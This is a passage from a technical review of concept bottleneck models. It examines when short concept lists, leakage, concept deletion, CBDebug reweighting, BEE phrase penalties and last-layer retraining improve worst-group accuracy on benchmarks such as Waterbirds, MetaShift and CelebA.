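Their main theorem covers least squares on concepts that are directions in the feature space of a pretrained network such as CLIP. According to the theorem, a shorter list brings a larger advantage if it loses nothing, and the harm from ε matters more as the number of training examples grows. The illustration agrees with both conclusions if the harm from ε is measured against a model without the layer, whose error keeps falling as data grows.

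The printed coefficients, however, can't be right. For 100 inputs, 20 examples, five concepts and ε = 0, they give an error of about 0.65. The true error is 0, because 20 noiseless examples determine five weights exactly. The mistake seems to be a step in the proof that replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with the product of the separate pseudoinverses, which isn't valid in general.

### Experiments with few examples and shifted data

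Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. GPT-4 proposed 20 concepts per class ("webbed feet", "cargo bed"), CLIP scored each image for each concept, and a linear model predicted the class from the scores. The training set ranged from 40 to 10,000 images. Short lists did better with few images and long lists with many. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the lists (under 100 against over 200 concepts in one place, 20 to 50 in another), so only the direction of the result is usable. With the same CLIP network, their lists also beat those of an earlier method by 7.3 to 17.7 points at every training size.

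On three other datasets (bird species, dishes of food and textures), the concept model beat a linear classifier on CLIP's full features when there were fewer than ten examples per class. With more data, the linear classifier did better. The illustration shows the same pattern, with the layer helping the group with 20 examples and hurting the group with 1,000.

The experiments that come closest to measuring worst-group error use MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what surrounds the main object. In one experiment, models learned to tell cats from dogs from 1,700 training images. The share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs in those images ranged from 0% to 13%. The concept model was more accurate than the classifier that used the full features, and its lead grew as these minority groups became rarer. The researchers had checked by hand that the list contained no concepts for the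 surroundings, so part of this gain may come from excluding the spurious cue.

In another experiment, the objects' settings changed between training and test. For example, the training photographs showed dogs on boats or surfboards, and the test photographs showed dogs on shelves. The concept model was more accurate in all 12 comparisons, usually by more than ten points. However, each test contained only one of the two classes, so a model that always answered "dog" would have scored 100% on a test of dogs. In a cleaner comparison, models were trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and tested on photographs of the same ten classes from another source. Accuracy was 78.8% with concepts and 70.4% without.

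These experiments show that a short, well-chosen list can outperform the full features when data is scarce or shifted. None of them included an equally narrow layer with unnamed units, so we don't know how much of the gain comes from the names and how much from the narrowness.

### When a wide or leaky layer hides a gap in the list

High accuracy is weak evidence that a concept list covers the task. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear layer whose units point in random directions can reproduce any linear classifier exactly, once it has as many units as the features have dimensions. Below that number, the expected error falls linearly as units are added. A model with hundreds of concepts may therefore be accurate whatever its concepts are. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), accuracy was close to a well-tuned ordinary network's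 when predictions used 804 concepts on average, but about 12% when they used 31.

Leakage can also hide a gap. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares complete and incomplete concept lists while varying how strictly training makes the units match their labels. Under loose training, the incomplete list was about as accurate as the complete one, because its units carried the missing information in addition to what their labels described. Under strict training, its accuracy dropped. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports a similar effect on bird photographs, where rounding each concept score to yes or no substantially lowered a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that, across several designs, layers with yes-or-no values leaked less but were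 often less accurate.

Researchers can test this directly by giving a classifier the true concept labels without the image and measuring how well it predicts the answer. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) divides the classifier's loss by the loss of a model that uses only class frequencies. A ratio near 0 means the concept labels nearly determine the answer, and a ratio of 1 means they are useless for predicting it. Researchers could compute this ratio separately for each group, as the coverage condition requires.

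The test is only as reliable as the attribute labels. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the 112 bird attributes as complete because they predict the species perfectly. But in the version of the data that Koh and colleagues introduced, a majority vote sets the attribute labels for each species, and every photograph of that species gets the same labels. A juvenile or a female with different plumage gets the labels of the typical adult, so the attributes look complete partly because the labels leave out this variation.

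### Robots with unfamiliar feet

On real data, nobody knows the true list of concepts, so *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images of two types of fictional robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule adds points for features such as a round head, antennae or a closed mouth, with the most points for pointy feet, and subtracts points for knees and elbows. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training images contain only six, while the test images contain all ten in equal numbers, so 40% of the test robots have unfamiliar feet.

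The researchers trained models on two concept lists. The first has seven concepts from the true rule, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The second is one that annotators might write after seeing only the training images, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in them. A network without a concept layer was 88% accurate. The table gives the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck model before and after the researchers replaced its concept values with the true ones.

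| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections | Familiar feet, after | Unfamiliar feet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule (7 concepts) | 84.5% | 92.0% | 93% | 91% |
| From the training images (12 concepts) | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92% | 77% |

The concept model beat the ordinary network only with the true list and after corrections. With the annotators' list, it lost one point on robots with familiar feet and 14 points on robots with unfamiliar feet. For a robot with unfamiliar feet, all six foot concepts are correctly "no", whether the feet are pointy or flat. Two such robots that differ only in their feet have identical layer contents, so g must give them the same answer. Reweighting the groups could not fix this, because the weights affect only how g uses the contents.

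Three other designs in the study let extra information from the image reach the prediction, which could in principle make up for the missing concept. None beat the ordinary network with the annotators' list, even after perfect corrections. One of them, the concept embedding model, replaces each yes-or-no value with a list of learned numbers. A small classifier trained on those numbers for robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. The same kind of classifier, trained on robots with familiar feet and applied to the unfamiliar ones, was between 30% and 90% accurate across four runs. The numbers therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that a model trained on the familiar cases could not reliably use.

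A second design computes the concepts and the answer from one shared encoding of the image. Retraining it without the concept labels raised accuracy by about 6 points on familiar feet and 11 on unfamiliar ones, averaged over four runs. Learning an incomplete list had therefore lowered accuracy for both groups, especially the uncovered one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete, although all the models it tested responded when the list was complete.

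Concept models did far better on the study's other task, checking whether a filled-in Sudoku board is valid. Here the list of concepts is complete by construction, because a board is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. With 600 training boards, the standard concept model judged 79.8% of the test boards itself, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. The concept labels may not explain the whole difference, because the concept model's design also had the rows, columns and blocks built in, while the ordinary network had to discover them. When the images were harder to read, the concept model's share fell to 58.8%, because one misjudged row is enough to make a valid board look invalid.

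Together, the two tasks suggest that a concept model does better when its list of concepts is complete, the rule linking concepts to answers is simple, and there are few examples. Skirzyński and colleagues caution that absolute accuracies on such simplified data may overestimate performance on real data.

### Who writes the list

The robot annotators correctly described every foot they saw, but their list failed the robots they had not seen. A list that people base on the majority's cases can fail a minority in the same way, even if nobody is prejudiced or careless. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that in medicine, concepts defined from images of the majority population may mean less for minority patients whose physiology differs, but it does not measure the effect.

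Language models can now write the list of concepts, but the problem remains. Skirzyński and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose 12 concepts for the robots and CLIP label them. Replacing all of the resulting model's concept scores with the true values lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%. Rounding its own scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the model had been relying on information in the scores beyond the named concepts. They found the same contrast on photographs of skin lesions, where corrections raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% when clinicians had labeled the seven concepts but did not help when CLIP had labeled them.

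A ready-made concept list can fail every group at once. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that a general-purpose list used in earlier work on Waterbirds had no concepts that separated waterbirds from landbirds well. That failure is easy to notice because it also lowers average accuracy.

Experts can also remove a needed concept for sensible reasons. In the robot study, knees are evidence against a robot being a Glorp, but the images are too coarse for the model to detect them. A practitioner could plausibly adopt a rule that knees may never count against a Glorp. This rule made the model ignore knees and raised its accuracy before corrections. However, correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points without the rule. Someone who checked only the accuracy before corrections would have approved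 the rule.

Even when a list names the right concepts, the training data may contain few examples of them where they matter. Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, counted how often each concept occurs within each class. The concept appears in fewer than 5% of the class's training images for 26.9% of class-concept pairs in CelebA, 33.9% in the skin-lesion data and 67.2% in the bird data. Many of these pairs are harmless, since some species never have a red throat. But the less often a concept occurred in a class, the worse the model represented it there. Their remedy blends an estimate from the pair's own images with one shared across classes and concepts. If the variance among a pair's images is ten times the variance among pairs, a pair with two images gets 17% of its estimate from its own images, and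 a pair with 100 images gets 91%.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, give the most general argument against dropping information. They model a college that ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. An applicant's true quality depends on the same features in both groups, but fewer disadvantaged applicants have the features that score highly. A simple score ignores some features and gives everyone who matches on the rest the same average value. They prove that whenever such a score gives applicants of different quality the same value, a more complex score does at least as well at every admission rate, both on the average quality of those admitted and on the share from the disadvantaged group. At some admission rate it does strictly better on both.

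Their example is a college that stops reading essays. Disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays can no longer benefit from them. If strong essays are rarer in the disadvantaged group, the college also has a reason to rate that group's members lower, because group membership now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. An incomplete layer could similarly push a trained model to rely on group membership, because any remaining information about the group would become more useful for prediction.

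The theorem compares scores a college could build if it already knew how every feature affects quality. A model has to estimate those effects from data. With 20 examples from a group, the full set of inputs gave that group the worst results in the least-squares illustration. The advantage of a small layer shrinks as the group gains examples. At ε = 0.1, the rare group would do better without the layer once it had 90 examples.

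## Does the layer keep spurious cues out?

A short list of concepts reduces what the model must learn from a rare group, but this helps little if the spurious cue also gets through the layer. Exclusion, the third condition, requires that the layer give g no information about the cue beyond what the core features already imply. On Waterbirds, g should not be able to infer whether a photograph shows land or water, except from what the bird's own features imply. A unit named "lake" plainly violates this condition. A unit named "webbed feet" can violate it less visibly, if its value is slightly higher near water or if the model predicts webbed feet because it has detected a lake.

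### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2020. They cut the birds out of the 200-species photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, chosen at random. In training, every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops.

| Model | Error on the original photographs | Error after the backgrounds change |
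|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Concept model, both stages trained jointly | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Concept model, second stage trained on predicted concepts | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Concept model, stages trained independently | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The concept models lost less accuracy. Their creators attribute this to species sharing concepts: many species have black wings, so the black-wing unit is trained on birds against many backgrounds, and no single background predicts black wings well. The creators add that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift, and they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

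Still, the concept models misidentified nearly half the birds. In the independently trained model, most of these errors must come from wrong concept values, because its second stage learned from the true concept labels, which determine the species perfectly in this data. The models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or roughly 8 of the 112 for each bird, compared with 3% on the original photographs. The concept predictor had apparently learned to use the background.

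The concept labels encouraged the layer to encode spurious cues. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that in the original bird data, one person labeled each photograph separately for 312 attributes and recorded how certain each judgment was. The 112-concept version keeps only one set of labels per species, so when each species also has its own background, the background alone is enough to predict all 112 labels in training. Sharing concepts across species makes that shortcut harder to learn, but it still fits all the training data.

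The problem also appears without pasted backgrounds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used interpretability methods to trace predictions back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This is expected when all images of a species share one set of concept labels, because a unit for wing color can get every training label right from the beak alone if the beak identifies the species. Tracing methods are imperfect, so the background test, which changes the input and counts errors, is stronger evidence.

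### When the list names the background

Concept lists written by language models or drawn from general vocabularies often include scenery. On Waterbirds, researchers can therefore delete the scenery concepts and see which groups improve.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, did this with a version of the data in which landbirds always appear on land and waterbirds always on water during training. Their units are recurring patterns that a separate network found in CLIP's features and that the method matched to words automatically. The classifier used five concepts per class.

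| Concepts available | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.6% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird concepts only | 96.8% | 91.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| No bird concepts | 95.0% | 85.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy in both rare groups by about 14 to 15 points and lowered it in each common group by just under 2. The exclusion condition predicts this pattern, including the loss, since the background did help in the common groups. A classifier that used only the background would get every bird in the rare groups wrong, but the one in the last row got more than a quarter of them right. Either the scenery concepts carry some information about the bird, or their values are noisy.

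Deleting concepts from a trained model can also lower its accuracy on some groups. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard linear second stage with one built from decision trees, which gives each concept its own curve instead of a single weight. Both could use about ten concepts per class from a list of 533. Deleting the scenery concepts from the tree-based model without retraining raised its accuracy on landbirds on water from 58.0% to 97.7%, but lowered it from 34.9% to 11.7% on waterbirds on land and from 89.3% to 36.1% on waterbirds on water. The model now labeled most birds of both kinds as landbirds, because the remaining terms had been fitted alongside the scenery terms and their total favored landbirds once those were gone.

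The paper reports that, after deletion, the linear model scores 0% in both rare groups and 100% in both common ones, and it calls the model a trivial predictor. Those figures would fit a perfect background classifier. A model that gave every image the same answer would instead get one whole class right and the other wrong, so the group figures are hard to trust. The overall score, which weights the two classes equally, is 50%, the same as guessing.

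Retraining the second stage on the bird concepts alone worked better. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 22.1% to 35.2% with the linear model and from 34.9% to 41.3% with the tree-based one, while accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 11 and 7 points. Both models still misclassified most waterbirds on land.

### CBDebug: mark, remove, reweight, retrain

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, which Eric Enouen and Sainyam Galhotra presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, turns this kind of editing into a procedure called CBDebug. It starts from the premise that saying "beach is irrelevant to bird type" takes a person far less effort than labeling the background of every training image.

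1. **Mark.** A person, or a language model, reads through the concepts that the trained model relies on and marks the spurious ones.
2. **Remove.** The method deletes the marked concepts from the second stage.
3. **Score.** It runs the old concept layer over every training image and keeps the marked concepts' scores. These serve as a rough label for how much beach, forest or lake each image contains.
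4. **Reweight.** It makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the answers at random, so that the marked scores no longer go with the answers. It then trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled copy from the original. If that classifier gives an example probability p of coming from the shuffled copy, the example's weight is p/(1 − p).
5. **Augment.** Images with low weights, in which the cue and the answer agree, have a high chance of being altered with material from a marked concept, such as a patch of bamboo. The answer stays the same.
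6. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered and reweighted data.

The weight in step 4 estimates how much more common an example would be if the cue and the answer were independent. If p is 0.8, the weight is 4. With exact background labels, the ideal weight for each Waterbirds group follows from the group sizes, because it is the share the group would have under independence divided by the share it has now. The paper reports the average weights that CBDebug gave each group for one user's markings:

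| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |

CBDebug ranked the four groups correctly without group labels, but its weights only partly removed the link between background and class. Under the ideal weights, 74% of each class's total weight falls on land backgrounds, so the background gives no information about the bird's class. Under CBDebug's weights, the land share is 88% for landbirds and 39% for waterbirds. The background is still a useful clue, but a weaker one than in the raw data, where the shares are 95% and 5%.

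Enouen and Galhotra tested two kinds of concept model. In one, CLIP scores each image against written concepts, and a sparse linear layer keeps about 10 to 30 of them. The other, PIP-Net, learns 100 to 200 types of image patch, and people work out afterwards what each type shows. Six computer science graduate students did the marking, and GPT-3.5 marked the written concepts in a separate run. The table gives worst-group accuracy at each stage, then average accuracy before and after the whole procedure. The MetaShift task is again to tell cats from dogs, indoors and outdoors.

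| Data, concepts, marker | Original | Removal only | Removal, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, patches, people | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 | 92.3 / 93.7 |
| MetaShift, patches, people | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 80.9 / 82.3 |
| Waterbirds, written, people | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 | 63.5 / 73.6 |
| MetaShift, written, people | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 | 92.9 / 93.4 |
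| Waterbirds, written, GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 58.3 | 63.5 / 76.0 |
| MetaShift, written, GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 / 93.0 |
| CelebA, written, GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 51.3 | 76.2 / 68.7 |

On skin lesions, the paper reports the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance. The original model scored 39.3, removal 41.7, ordinary retraining 37.7 and CBDebug 58.0.

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy in every test with written concepts. According to the paper, the remaining concepts may partly encode the deleted ones, and a model that relied on the cue may never have learned to use the concepts it needs. The damage is greatest with short lists, because deleting a few of 20 concepts removes much of the model's input. GPT-3.5 marked more concepts for removal than the people did, and deleting them left worst-group accuracy at 2.5% on Waterbirds. Bénard and colleagues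 saw the same failure on another version of MetaShift, where the beds in the training photographs mostly had cats on them. When they deleted the cat concept from a linear model, its accuracy on photographs of beds with dogs fell from 78% to zero.

Ordinary retraining has a different weakness: the cue still predicts the label in the training data. After users removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake", the retrained Waterbirds model picked up "water", and for landbirds it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo". After CBDebug, the top concepts for both classes all described the bird. The model still got more than 40% of the worst group wrong, so a model can perform badly even when its top concepts look free of the cue.

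Some of the gains are uncertain. On Waterbirds with written concepts and human marking, results had a standard deviation of about 16 points across sessions, and users agreed on only about half of their markings. On both Waterbirds runs with written concepts, and on CelebA, reweighting without the augmentation step did slightly better than the full method. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

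Enouen and Galhotra also compared CBDebug with two methods that find the rare cases without concepts. Just Train Twice trains a model once, then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network beside the main one and gives extra weight to the examples that are hard for the biased network. On Waterbirds, with the same patch-based model, worst-group accuracy was 71.9% for the untouched model, 71.7% with Just Train Twice, 75.4% with Learning from Failure and 79.4% with CBDebug. On MetaShift, the three methods reached 51.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%, in the same order, and the last two are too close to separate. Human marking therefore helped somewhat, but Learning from Failure achieved about half of CBDebug's gain on Waterbirds, and nearly three-quarters of it on MetaShift, without any marking.

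### Leakage

Spurious cues can leak through a unit even when its name refers only to a legitimate concept. A unit for "webbed feet" is supposed to hold a yes or a no, but it usually holds a number such as 0.93, and the second stage can learn that 0.97 tends to mean "webbed feet, on water" while 0.93 means "webbed feet, on land". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that such soft values keep carrying extra information even after the usual remedies, such as training the concept stage without access to the final answer and adding spare unnamed units to absorb whatever the concepts miss.

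This example uses invented numbers to show how leakage affects a rare group. The answer y is +1 or −1, and the background a agrees with y in 95% of the training cases. A unit labeled "bird shape" holds y + 0.5a plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5, so some background has leaked into it. A second unit, labeled "background", holds a exactly. The second stage is a least-squares fit.

| What the second stage uses | Cue agrees (95% of cases) | Cue disagrees (5%) | Average |
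|---|---|---|---|
| Both units, ordinary training | 100.0% | 36% | 96.8% |
| "Bird shape" only | 99.9% | 84% | 99.1% |
| Both units, equal weight for every group | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Deleting the background unit raises accuracy on the rare cases from 36% to 84%, but retraining can't raise it further because the remaining bird unit still has background information mixed into it. With both units present and the groups weighted equally, the second stage learns to subtract half of the background unit from the bird unit, which cancels the leak. Deleting a named cue from a leaky layer therefore also removes the information needed to correct for the leak. Deletion does give the best average accuracy here.

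The amount of leakage depends on how the two stages are trained. In joint training, the error on the final answer also adjusts the concept units, which rewards encoding extra useful information in them. Koh and colleagues control this with the weight on the concept labels, which they set at 0.01 on the bird data, so the final answer still dominates training. If the concept stage trains first, the final answer no longer shapes the units, but the second stage still learns from their soft values and can use any extra information in them. Independent training prevents this because the second stage learns only from true yes-or-no labels. However, the independent model had a higher error on the ordinary bird photographs, 24.0% against 19.9% for the joint model. After the backgrounds changed, the two had the same error, so the joint model's greater openness to leakage did no measurable harm in that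 test. The harm came from the faulty concept predictor.

Researchers measure leakage in several ways, and each catches something different.

One test for hidden content is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. A model that uses its units as labeled should improve, while one that relies on hidden content can get worse. Koh and colleagues found that error rose slightly after correction in a joint X-ray model with a very low concept weight. A forum post, *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test on bird photographs, using the original per-image labels instead of the species-wide ones. Correction lowered accuracy even for models whose stages were trained one after the other, and much more for jointly trained ones.

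Another test is to plant false concepts. Bénard and colleagues added irrelevant concepts whose scores were noisy copies of real ones and counted how many the second stage picked. On Waterbirds, with a limit of five concepts per class, 78% of the concepts the linear model picked were planted, while the tree-based model picked none of them. The same linear method, applied to satellite images, used "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake. Deleting 13 plainly irrelevant concepts from a linear classifier of everyday photographs cut its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The tree-based version had only five such concepts, and deleting them lowered accuracy by about one point. Trees help only when one listed concept stands in for another, so information that no listed concept describes can still get through.

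A third measure asks whether something outside the list can be read off the model's behavior, and a 2026 study did this for gender.

### Gender in a concept model

A layer of objects and actions could make a classifier fairer if it hid people's faces and bodies. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* tested this idea on 20,792 photographs of men and women, each showing one of 200 actions, such as frying or pedaling. GPT-3 generated up to 1,976 concepts, CLIP scored them, and a sparse linear layer predicted the action.

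To measure bias, Tong, Salaun and their co-authors tried to guess each person's gender from the action the model had predicted. Gender can be guessed to some extent even from correct labels, because men and women do different things in the photographs. They therefore corrupted the correct labels at random until these were as inaccurate as the model's predictions, and measured how well gender could be guessed from them. They subtracted this from the result for the model's predictions. The difference, called bias amplification, is the association with gender that the model added.

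| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on CLIP features | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Concept model | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Concept model, top-scoring concepts only | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| Classifier on CLIP features, with adversary | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Concept model, top-scoring concepts only, with adversary | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The concept layer alone cut the amplification by half a point and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Setting all but the highest concept scores for each image to zero cut the amplification more and lowered accuracy less, probably because hundreds of small scores together encode hidden information. Adversarial training adds a second model that is trained to predict gender from the main model's predictions, while the main model is trained to make that prediction fail. This helped the ordinary classifier nearly as much as it helped the concept model, but it requires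 gender labels.

Deleting suspicious concepts was less effective. A language model picked out 46, but removing them and retraining did not improve fairness. Zeroing them at test time without retraining cut the amplification by 0.3 points and accuracy by about 0.6. The proof about random units in *VLG-CBM* suggests why removing them and retraining didn't help. CLIP's scores are linear functions of its features, which in this version are 512 numbers per image, so many hundreds of concepts can together reproduce nearly all of what those features contain. Removing 46 hardly limits what the rest can express. In Waterbirds models with 10 to 30 concepts, each deletion removes real capacity, which makes retraining useful but removal alone destructive.

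The study measures only how much the predictions depend on gender. It does not report accuracy for men and women separately, so it can't show whether predictions improved for either group.

### When the cue never fails in training

Group DRO needs training examples in which the cue and the answer disagree. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau et al., 2024) removed those examples from three benchmarks and trained linear classifiers on frozen features, using CLIP for the images and a text model for the comments. In the remaining Waterbirds data, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. A classifier that uses only the background has low loss in both groups, so reweighting them would not penalize it.

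Their method, BEE, gets the missing information from words. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so the direction of each class's weights can be compared with that of any phrase. BEE starts each class's weights at the embedding of its name, trains normally, and looks for phrases the weights moved toward. A language model and a dictionary first remove phrases that are part of the class's meaning, leaving ones like "forest" and "lifeguard". BEE then keeps those that are much closer to one class than to another.

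The researchers then retrain with a penalty on each such phrase. The penalty is the average squared difference between each class's similarity to the phrase and the mean similarity across classes, multiplied by 100² to match the scale of CLIP's scores. If "lake" has a similarity of 0.30 with waterbirds and 0.20 with landbirds, each class is 0.05 from the mean, so the penalty is 10,000 × 0.0025 = 25. The training loss includes a tenth of the average penalty over all phrases. Once the two similarities are equal, adding a lake to a picture raises both classes' scores by the same amount, so it can't change the answer.

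| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error training | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Group DRO | 38.9% | 8.1% | 18.7% |
| Penalty on random unrelated phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

Group DRO was no better than average-error training on any of the three datasets, while the naming penalty gained 15 points on Waterbirds and 13 on CivilComments. Average accuracy also rose, from 72.7% to 79.8% on Waterbirds. Penalizing random phrases as a control gained about 3 points on Waterbirds, so about 3 of the 15 points there come from having any penalty at all. On CelebA the naming penalty did almost nothing. This may be because BEE found spurious phrases ("man", "actor" and "hat") only for people who are not blond, although the paper does not test this.

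BEE uses names without a structured layer. The classifier still receives all of CLIP's features, and the names only specify what it should ignore. Choosing what to ignore takes someone's judgment that scenery does not make a bird a waterbird, which the data can't supply. Rao and colleagues had the same kind of training data, and their deletions relied on the same kind of judgment. Models can pick up cues like these without ordinary testing revealing it. BEE flagged firemen as a cue for "fire truck" in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs. The classifier correctly labeled every generated picture of a peafowl without firemen, but it predicted "fire truck" in 93% of cases when firemen stood next to the bird.

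### Retraining the last layer, with no concepts at all

The case against using structured layers to keep spurious cues out rests on a simpler method, which retrains only the last layer on held-out data with equally sized groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed it in a paper whose title claims that it is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations. Păduraru and colleagues summarize that work as showing that core and spurious features tend to be linearly separable in a network's final representation. If so, changing the last layer's weights can be enough.

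The last row of the leakage example is this method. Keeping the cue and learning to discount it beat deleting it, because the new layer could cancel background that had mixed into the bird unit. The layer therefore doesn't have to exclude the cue for the worst group to do well, as long as g does not rely on it. Balanced data can prevent that reliance even when g has access to the cue.

CBDebug's results with written concepts support the same conclusion. CBDebug also retrains only the last layer, and most of the improvement comes from reweighting. On Waterbirds with GPT-3.5's markings, worst-group accuracy was 38.0% after removal and ordinary retraining, and 61.9% after removal and reweighted retraining, without the augmentation step. The concept names helped mainly by substituting for the missing group labels.

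Later tests by Hill and colleagues and in the 2026 reproducibility study limit the claim but do not overturn it. The gain depends on balanced held-out data, and group DRO generally corrected more on small data sets.

On the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, concept models have much lower worst-group accuracy than methods that use group labels. The figures below are from the studies described so far.

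| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (Jo and colleagues, 2025) | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary network with well-chosen settings (Idrissi and colleagues, 2021) | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| Patch-based concept model after CBDebug | 79.4% | not tested |
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP features (*Refining Skewed Perceptions*, 2024) | 72.3% | not listed |
| Written concepts after CBDebug, GPT-3.5 marking | 58.3% | 51.3% |
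| Written concepts, untouched | 25.8% | 8.7% |

Jo and colleagues' extension of group DRO scored about the same as group DRO on both benchmarks, so the leading methods of 2025 differ little here. The networks in the table differ in size and pretraining, and group DRO and the tuned baseline both used group labels, though the baseline used them only to choose its settings. These differences don't easily explain the gap between the two CLIP rows on Waterbirds. A plain classifier on CLIP features, trained to minimize average error, did 14 points better in the worst group than a concept layer on CLIP features that had been through a full round of debugging. The short list of written concepts had probably lost information about the birds, since the concept model's average accuracy was only 63.5% before debugging and 76.0% after.

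Which approach works depends largely on whether examples that break the cue are available. Last-layer retraining and group DRO both need them. With even a few hundred such images and their group labels, balanced retraining is simpler than writing and checking a concept list. In the versions of Waterbirds with no exceptions in training, neither method has anything to balance. The names on a concept list then provide information that reweighting the training set cannot, and using them raised rare-group accuracy by about 14 points in both BEE's test and Rao and colleagues' deletions.

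## When a gain for the worst group costs the average

Even when a layer holds what every group needs and leaves out the spurious cues, the correct answer for the same contents can differ between groups. Improving predictions for one group then makes them worse for another. The fourth condition, a rule shared by all groups, excludes such conflicts, so it determines whether the worst group can gain without another group losing.

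### Two words, one pronunciation

Some speakers in the Southern United States pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. In an invented example, a phoneme layer converts 1,000 one-word recordings into the phonemes of "pin". Of these, 900 come from speakers who pronounce the two words differently, and all of them meant "pin". The other 100 come from speakers who merge the words, and 60 of them meant "pen".

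A recognizer that receives only the phonemes gets 1,000 identical inputs, so it can vary only the probability q of writing "pen". Its error rate is q for speakers who pronounce the two words differently and 0.6 − 0.2q for speakers who merge them, so its average error rate is 0.06 + 0.88q. If it always writes "pin", its error rate is 6% on average and 60% in the merged group. Writing each word half the time gives the lowest worst-group error. This lowers the merged group's error rate to 50% but raises the other speakers' from 0 to 50%, so the average also rises to 50%.

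These pairs of error rates form a Pareto frontier, the set of combinations from which no available model can lower one group's error without raising another's. Here the frontier is a straight line, and each point gained by merged speakers costs the others five. Training can only choose a place on that line. Changing the layer can move the line itself:

| What the layer contains | Rule | Speakers who keep the words apart | Speakers who merge them | Average |
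|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonemes | Always "pin" | 0% | 60% | 6% |
| Phonemes | Guess evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Phonemes and a dialect marker | "Pen" for speakers who merge | 0% | 40% | 4% |
| Phonemes and sentence context | Follow the context | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| All three | Follow the context only for speakers who merge | 0% | 5% | 0.5% |

The table assumes that the sentence context ("write it with a ...") points to the right word 95% of the time. If the context were always right, it would remove the conflict, but at 95% a small conflict remains because g sometimes overrides a correct vowel. Using the dialect marker, which a system might estimate from how the speaker says "ten" or "gem", doesn't lower accuracy for any group.

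### Why a shared rule removes the trade

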